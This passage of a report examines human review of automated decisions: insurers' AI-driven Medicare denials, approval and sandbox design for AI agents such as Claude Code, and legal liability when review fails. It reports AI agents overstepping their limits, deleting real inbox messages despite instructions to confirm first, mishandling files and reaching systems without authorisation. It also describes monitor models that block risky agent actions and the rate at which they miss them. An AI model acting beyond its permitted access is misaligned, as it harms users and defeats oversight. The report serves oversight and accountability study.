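- errors in the insurer's medical criteria, which a clinician may simply apply to the next patient, as Cigna's second doctor seems to have done.

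Wrong approvals are probably the least worrying of these, because the patient's own doctor has already recommended the treatment, so it makes sense to use limited clinical time on denials. The doctor's recommendation is also evidence against each denial, so the insurer's clinician needs to learn why the doctor made it. California requires the clinician to consider the recommendation, while Arizona's law doesn't mention it.

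Even if Frances Walter had lived in one of these states, its law might not have protected her. Federal Medicare law overrides many state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as the dismissed claims against UnitedHealth show, so patients like her depend mainly on federal rules.

### Checks on the criteria and the software

According to KFF, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers since 2024 to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs directly. Insurers may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that a service is medically necessary, and may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete.

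Reviewing a system's rules can catch faults that reviews of individual decisions can miss. STAT reported that UnitedHealth used secret rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, out of rehabilitation. A regulator could catch such a rule by comparing it with Medicare's criteria, but would first need access to it.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, also told insurers in February 2024 that they could use software to predict a patient's length of stay but could not end her care based on that prediction alone. The word "alone" creates the same difficulty as Arizona's "solely".

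California examines the software more directly. Health plans must submit their review procedures, including how they use and oversee software, to the state regulator for approval. The software must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and revise it to "maximize accuracy and reliability", and the regulator can inspect it and impose penalties.

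The law sets no minimum accuracy for the software and doesn't require anyone outside the insurer to test it before use. This gap matters because an insurer may be the only organisation with the data to test its software and has little reason to publish bad results. When STAT published its investigation, naviHealth had released no scientific study of how nH Predict performed in practice, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

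Federal regulators also know little about particular classes of decisions. Insurers report total requests and denials for each Medicare contract, which usually includes several plans, without separating nursing home stays from scans or surgery. An insurer with a 7.7% denial rate might refuse a small share of everything or a large share of one service. CMS is collecting more detailed figures in a pilot and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. A separate rule would have made insurers examine how prior authorisation affected people with certain social risk factors, but the Trump administration said in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

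### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026, CMS began testing it for several more in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some treatments for orthopaedic pain. Private companies use AI and other technology to help review the requests.

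When CMS announced the pilot in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse coverage. It also excluded emergency care, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and any service where a significant delay would pose a substantial risk to patients. These exclusions limit the pilot largely to care that can wait, which gives patients more time to get a wrong denial corrected, though those in severe pain may still suffer in the meantime.

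The companies' pay is a weak point because they receive a share of the spending that their reviews avoid. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, but a company still gains when it refuses care and the patient gives up. Clinicians make the refusals, but they work for the same company, so the incentive remains. It would be a stronger safeguard to have outside clinicians decide a sample of cases as an audit, especially if the company lost more money from wrong refusals than it had earned from them.

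Starting WISeR in a few states lets CMS measure harm before expanding the programme. CMS did the same with prior authorisation for regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys, which it introduced in selected states in 2014 and nationally in 2020. KFF reports that the ambulance programme saved about $650 million over four years and met its requirements, which included maintaining access and quality of care. Those results are weak evidence about WISeR, since deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance journey is quite different from deciding whether she needs an implant.

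### How long patients wait

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had 7 days to answer a standard prior authorisation request, down from 14. If the insurer refuses, it has up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal about care the patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health. A patient who gets a refusal on day 7 and takes 10 days to appeal may wait until day 47 for a decision. She usually goes without the treatment in the meantime unless she can pay for it herself.

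A patient already in a nursing home has less time to appeal. Federal rules require at least two days' notice before her coverage ends, and she generally has to request a fast independent review by noon the day before it ends. A patient who is in pain or confused could easily miss that deadline. According to UnitedHealth's filing, she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide before she knows the insurer's full reasons. If she stays and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for the extra days.

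California's state-regulated plans must decide within five business days of receiving the information they need, or within 72 hours when the patient's health faces an imminent and serious threat. A plan may not stop care already under way until the treating clinician knows of the decision and has agreed to a suitable care plan.

### The denials that nobody appeals

Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,000 decisions, which was 9% of all denials. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

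KFF points out that some denials may have been reversed only because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the original request. An insurer could avoid these reversals by asking for the document before denying the request.

The results also vary too much between insurers to be a simple measure of quality. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51.0%, but patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials. Kaiser also usually runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before anyone files a request.

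As with the British disability appeals, the success rate of appeals can't be applied to the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. But even if only a quarter were wrong, that would be about 900,000 denials, more than twice the number insurers reversed. If independent doctors decided the cases in an audit sample of 400 unappealed denials, CMS could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

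Such a sample would come too late for someone like Frances Walter, who needed a clinician to examine her before day 17, or an insurer that kept paying until one had. Van Terheyden already had his test result and faced a $350 bill, so a late correction could still repay him in full. But he got the correction only because he kept appealing and reached a doctor who didn't have to apply Cigna's criteria. Other patients denied for the same reason would get their money only if Cigna changed the condition and reopened their claims.

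## Software agents: approving actions, kinds of action or access

The insurers' software flagged claims and predicted discharge dates, and the insurers then refused to pay. An AI agent can also carry out a decision itself. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines agents as components built on large language models that reason or plan about a task and act toward a goal, including by using tools. A tool is a function in other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund.

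A company that uses an agent has the same three options as the benefits agency, but much less time for each decision. In per-decision review, a person approves every action before it runs. Class review can mean deciding in advance which kinds of action need a person's approval. Reviewing the system's rules and limits includes restricting the data, accounts and tools the agent can reach. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is.

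### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop's agent answers customers, issues refunds and changes account details. On a typical day it takes 4,000 actions: 3,000 look-ups and draft replies, 800 small refunds, 150 changes of delivery address and 50 riskier requests. These figures and the limits below are illustrative.

If staff spent 30 seconds approving each action, they would need about 33 hours of work a day. Half a minute also isn't long enough to find out whether a customer returned a coat. If they approved only the 50 riskier requests and spent five minutes on each, they would need just over four hours.

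| Action | What happens | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current customer's orders; draft a reply | Runs freely | Customer service manager |
| Change the delivery address of an order | Runs freely; the customer can undo it until the parcel leaves | Customer service manager |
| Refund up to 50 to the original card | Runs freely, but the money leaves at noon the next day | Finance manager |
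| Refund more than 50 | Waits for a person | Finance manager |
| Change the email address used to log in | Waits for a person | Head of security |
| Refund to a different card; read other customers' records | Impossible | Head of security |

"Impossible" means the shop's payment and customer systems block the action, whatever the agent tries. Telling the agent not to do something is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design therefore enforces the limits outside the agent. At the shop, the payment system should reject a refund of 51 unless a member of staff has approved it.

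The shop should name the person who sets each limit, because different people understand different risks. The finance manager knows how much the shop can afford to lose, but may not realise that changing a customer's email address can lock her out of her account. If nobody is assigned to set the limits, the engineer who connects the agent may give it an ordinary staff login, with every permission that staff have.

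### When people approve each action

Most of the published figures concern agents that write software, such as Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to request approval for every file change and command by default, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

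Users may accept most requests because most are harmless, so a high acceptance rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that they are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

Anthropic also reports a test with planted errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

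Errors were rarer here than in most earlier experiments on automation bias, which makes the conditions closer to real work. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote a feature that replaces these requests.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents, found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which works only if they notice a problem before the agent has finished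 the action. The Greek Courier's repost of the study (2026) notes that the automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and that part of the change may come from people adjusting the cautious default settings to their preferences.

Independent evidence also suggests that people often approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

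Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). Wu and colleagues still found this association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their behaviour, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

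The content of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The shop could make the same mistake by asking staff to approve "refund 48213". A more useful request would show that the agent would send 310 to a customer who has not returned the item, and that staff can cancel the payment until noon tomorrow.

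*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also recommends making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. It suggests letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, a member of staff who refuses a refund of 310 might next be asked to approve one of 300.

### Approving kinds of action in advance

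Rules set in advance should reduce the number of approval requests and leave people more attention for those that remain. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action, and another was asked to approve only those that an AI model referred to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

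| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although its difference from the second group could be due to chance. This was mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people approved them 46% of the time.

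The simulation put nobody's real money or data at risk, and the experiment can't show why people with their own rules approved more. But it suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it decides a case outright. The shop can write more precise rules than Yan's participants could, because it knows which refunds it normally makes. A rule like "Never refund to a different card" decides every case of that kind, so a tired employee doesn't have to.

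A rule can also allow far too much. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so approving one kind of action in practice allowed nearly everything.

Defining kinds of action by their effects, such as spending or deleting, avoids this problem, but someone has to sort the tools correctly. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their names and descriptions, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The shop has few enough tools to sort by hand. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference, so the shop also shouldn't automatically turn them into a standing rule.

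Another option is to have software review each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It is a form of routing that uses a second AI model's judgement instead of a numerical threshold. The model blocks actions that look risky, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

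The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a separate sample of 10,000. Anthropic says the feature is a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip approval, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. It doesn't recommend the feature as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The reviewing model comes from the same family as the agent, so they may share some of the blind spots that Ghanem describes.

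### Limiting what the agent can reach

Access limits make many approvals unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a closed-off area in which Claude Code can work without asking. The agent can change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved internet addresses, and the user gets a request only if the agent tries to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%.

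An 84% reduction would cut 100 requests in a session to 16. The paid testers did worst after 50 or more requests, so people might review the remaining 16 more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure that. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers.

A sandbox takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. It also doesn't prevent wrong actions within its limits. An agent that can refund up to 50 can still refund the wrong customer, and the shop will need a record of the agent's actions to find out which one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers restricted their agents' access, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

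In 2026, agents being tested reached external systems without authorisation, so organisations also need to check that their access limits work. The shop can do this with test accounts before launch and after every change to its systems. The payment system should reject an unapproved refund of 51 made with the agent's login, and the customer database should block access to another customer's record.

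### Why undo matters more than size

A rule that sends only large transactions to a person can miss harmful actions that can't be undone. Suppose the agent wrongly approves a refund of 400 and also gives a customer's address to someone she is hiding from. Staff can cancel the refund before the money leaves the shop at noon the next day, but they can't undo the disclosure. Under this rule, a person would review the refund but not the disclosure.

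Ghanem lists reversibility and consequence as separate criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow. Claude Code's automated review follows a similar principle. According to Anthropic, the agent can edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits later in the project's version history. Deleting shared data or sending it outside the company gets much closer scrutiny.

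Small actions can also add up. If the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly refunds 25 to each of 2,000 customers in a day, the shop loses 50,000, although each refund is well below the limit of 50. A stop condition that halts refunds at 25,000 a day would leave room for the usual 800 refunds, worth 20,000 at an average of 25, but would stop the faulty ones after 1,000. Staff can still cancel those 1,000 because the money doesn't leave until the next day.

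The delay works only if someone looks in time, as with the cleaner's housing support. If an employee checks the list of refunds at nine each morning, she has three hours to cancel any mistakes. A 30-second "undo" button would help someone who has just sent the wrong email, but it does little when an agent takes 4,000 actions a day with nobody watching. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which would suit someone following the agent's work.

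When the agent only drafts messages, staff can take as long as they like to correct them before sending them. But if staff have to send hundreds of drafts a day, they may approve them as automatically as the paid testers approved commands. It makes more sense to require drafts only for messages that could do lasting harm, such as those that disclose personal information, and let the agent send routine delivery updates itself.

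Payments to an outside account and disclosures of private information can become impossible to undo immediately, so the shop should either require a person to approve them first or prevent the agent from making them. Sometimes the shop can choose a more reversible alternative. For example, it could offer store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, though a customer entitled to a refund shouldn't have to accept credit.

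Some drastic actions can't wait for a person to review them, as in the case of the taxi driver suspected of assault. If a customer reports that someone has taken over her account, the agent should lock it at once, and staff can unlock it an hour later if the report turns out to be false.

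## Who is accountable and who pays when review fails

Accountability means having to explain a decision and put it right, while liability means having to pay for the harm or being punished for it. Either can exist without the other. If the online shop's agent reveals a customer's address to someone she is hiding from, the head of security may have to explain why the agent had access to the address, but the shop will probably pay any compensation. The invented benefits agency could explain the cleaner's case in full and restore her support without paying for the flat she lost. It could also pay to settle her claim without ever explaining why it counted her pay by calendar month.

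### Blaming the person closest to the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The person then protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident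 worse, but she objects that the public story left out everyone who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking down, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts something similar in hospitals, where a nurse serving as the "human in the loop" may take the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice.

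Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish notes that the operators couldn't see the malfunction, and that investigators had already faulted the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. An official reviewing the cleaner's file is easier to blame than the Therac-25 operators. She had the file open and her name is on the approval, so it looks as if she could have stopped the mistake, even if the file showed only a monthly total.

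Elish writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reviewers see their own responsibility. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software let each participant choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

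Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. But in this experiment the software improved decisions only in the single-option group, where it had removed any real choice. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. If an agency gives its officials "approve" and "reject" buttons but nobody can realistically use "reject", it has arguably given them only one option.

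### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules software

Researchers have studied the legal risk of doctors more than that of any other reviewers. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which American adults read about an ovarian cancer case. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

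In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of ordinary citizens.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
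|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Higher | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Higher | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it raised American ratings by only 0.42 points. The public may have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples also came from different survey panels.

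All the groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice and gave the higher dose as less reasonable than one who accepted the standard advice. In the later experiments, though, doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give a higher dose and gave standard care were rated about as reasonable as doctors who followed the AI. Legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unorthodox advice from software, and these results suggest that it may not. But the participants were rating short written stories, heard no witnesses and didn't have to agree on a verdict.

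A second group of experiments concerns radiologists who miss something the software found. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage. If the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. If he had first read it without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

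AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the 53% figure was nearly the same as the figure for scenarios where the radiologist used no AI. Michael Bernstein, who led earlier work on the same question, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. Jurors were also more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI and, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, when they knew the AI's error rates.

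This gives a reviewer a reason to agree with the software even when she doubts it. Suppose she disagrees with it in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. If she always overrules it, 60 people get the right decision and have no reason to complain, but 40 get a wrong decision for which she alone is responsible. If she always agrees, 60 people get a wrong decision, but she can blame the software each time. A reviewer worried about her own position would always agree, which leaves 20 more people with wrong decisions. Recording her view before she sees the output helps keep her check independent and also makes it safer for her to disagree.

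### The case for a named reviewer

Patients often want one identifiable person to answer for a decision. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." A claimant can ask a named official what she read, how long she had and why she agreed. An institution can more easily respond by just describing its policy, and dozens of its staff may each have contributed a little to the mistake. Holding one reviewer responsible can make her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure she had little control over, but that might be better than holding nobody responsible.

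The physicians in that study also accepted that they remain responsible, but said they don't control how the software works. One thought that developers should share responsibility but doubted that they would. A doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, who signs the treatment orders, also wonders how much of the blame for bad advice belongs to the developers.

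The case for naming a responsible person would be stronger if responsibility also made her more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and could then change their own. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though that difference could be due to chance. A fourth group, which saw reminders about responsibility when their diagnosis and ChatGPT's disagreed, got 71.7%.

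Each group had only 24 physicians, and reminders may lose their effect after people have seen hundreds of them. Still, the result does not support the idea that a signature alone improves a review. Naming the reviewer seems most useful when she had the time and evidence to reach her own view. The agency's record of the cleaner's case should also name the manager who allowed 12 minutes a file and the official who approved the pay calculation, because both influenced the 3,000 payday errors more than any reviewer did.

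### Why a shared rule lets people sue together

Suppose each payday error costs a claimant two months' support, or 1,000. If a lawyer would charge 5,000 to bring one case, nobody sues. A group case for all 3,000 people might cost 300,000, which is only 100 each, and would be worth 3 million. The 2,000 people with isolated errors can't share costs like this, because winning one case proves nothing about the next. (These costs are illustrative.)

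American courts allow a class action only if the members' claims share a question whose answer settles something important for all of them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, mainly because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, so the claims lacked a common question. A rule or score that software applies to everyone could supply one.

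The leading test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs say that Workday's AI tools disproportionately screen out people because of their race, sex, age or disability. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on *disparate impact*, which is when a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

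The law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says she did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported the theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

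In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims as a collective action, which people have to join individually. She saw a unified policy in the alleged use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday file a mid-case appeal against a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

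The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their other claims as a class action. They said individual cases would be too complex and expensive to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that Workday gave all its customers the same screening technology, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

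On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that a court would have to examine every job separately, because two companies built the three features at issue, each customer switches them on and configures them for itself, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

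Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's argument about recruiters would be strong if recruiters read every application before seeing a score, but it is weaker where they opened only the applications the tool had ranked highest. The argument about missing evidence arises partly because the employer or Workday holds any records. An applicant can't see whether software scored her, so she needs one of them to have kept a log.

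If Workday wins on this point, adding a recruiter to each decision would make it harder for applicants to sue together, even if the recruiters nearly always followed the ranking. Applicants with the same complaint would each have to sue alone, and most would probably give up.

### Error rates as evidence

In negligence cases, claimants generally have to show that an organisation failed to guard against a harm it could have foreseen. If an audit has found that 32 of 100 decisions in one class were wrong, the organisation will find it very hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts can also order organisations to hand over such records, as a judge did with documents about UnitedHealth's AI Review Board.

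The invented agency makes 250 payday errors a month. If it audits the faulty class at the end of March and corrects the rule by the end of April, it will have made 1,000 errors, 250 of them after it knew about the problem. If it ignores the audit, it will have made 3,000 errors by the end of the year, 2,250 of them after it knew. If it never audits, it will also have made 3,000 errors, but no document will show that anybody knew.

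An agency that intends to correct its mistakes has good financial reasons to measure them, because it will owe less, but one that expects to do nothing is safer not measuring them. SNAP's cost-sharing similarly tempts states not to look for errors, since a state pays more when its own reviewers find more of them.

Missing data can also help a defendant. Workday told the court that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Employers have good privacy reasons not to collect some of this information, but without it neither side can easily test whether a tool disadvantages older applicants.

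An organisation can't always escape liability by not knowing that its system is making bad decisions. It can be negligent for failing to find out what a careful organisation would have discovered, and disparate-impact claims don't require knowledge. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use an organisation's later fix to prove it was negligent, but this protection usually doesn't cover the audit that revealed the problem.

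Some safety systems go further and keep error reports out of court. Since 2005, US law has let hospitals share analyses of their mistakes with approved safety organisations in confidence, while patients can still obtain their own medical records. A similar rule might encourage agencies to audit, but the cleaner could struggle to prove that her agency had known about the payday fault for months. Compulsory audits seem better for her, because an agency couldn't protect itself by choosing not to look for faults. A law could then impose lower penalties on agencies that promptly correct what they find and repay the people affected.

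### How responsibility is divided between developer and deployer

When the fault lies in the rule, the developer and the deployer may each have a plausible reason to blame the other. Workday told The Spokesman-Review in a statement that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". An employer might answer that it can't examine how the software ranks people.

The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems roughly according to what each party controls. The developer has to test the system, design it for human oversight and write instructions. The deployer has to follow those instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

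If the invented agency had bought its software from a company, the obvious party to blame would be the developer if the code added up pay incorrectly, or the agency if nobody switched on an available setting for four-weekly pay. Blame for many real faults is harder to assign. The developer may have mentioned the limitation on page 140 of the manual, or the agency may never have told the developer that some claimants are paid every four weeks.

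This division mostly determines whom a regulator can pursue. The AI Act provides for fines but gives the people harmed no general right to compensation. The Dutch fine against Uber also goes to the state, so the suspended drivers would have to claim separately for their lost income.

### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her, and she asked SCHUFA which data it had used and how. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

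The bank couldn't explain to the woman how her score was calculated because it had never seen the calculation, and SCHUFA claimed that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the rules by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

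Under the judgment, the organisation that can explain the score is accountable. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how their data led to the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

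The GDPR lets people claim compensation for losses and distress, but they have to prove that a breach of the law harmed them. An organisation is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The woman would therefore need to show that SCHUFA owed her an explanation and that its failure to give one harmed her.

If a bank employee seriously examines each application, the bank may no longer be drawing strongly on the score. The score then no longer counts as a decision, and the bank alone has to answer for the refusal. That is fair if the employee really made up her own mind, so the bank's sole accountability is another reason to check whether she did.

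### New rules for defective software, and a proposal that failed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by defective software has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the developer was careless.

Outsiders often can't prove such things about software, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is at least likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

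The directive also does not reduce a developer's liability to the injured person when someone else's act or omission, such as a reviewer's, contributed to the damage. If defective software misses a brain bleed and a radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A contract between the developer and the hospital can't take away the patient's claim.

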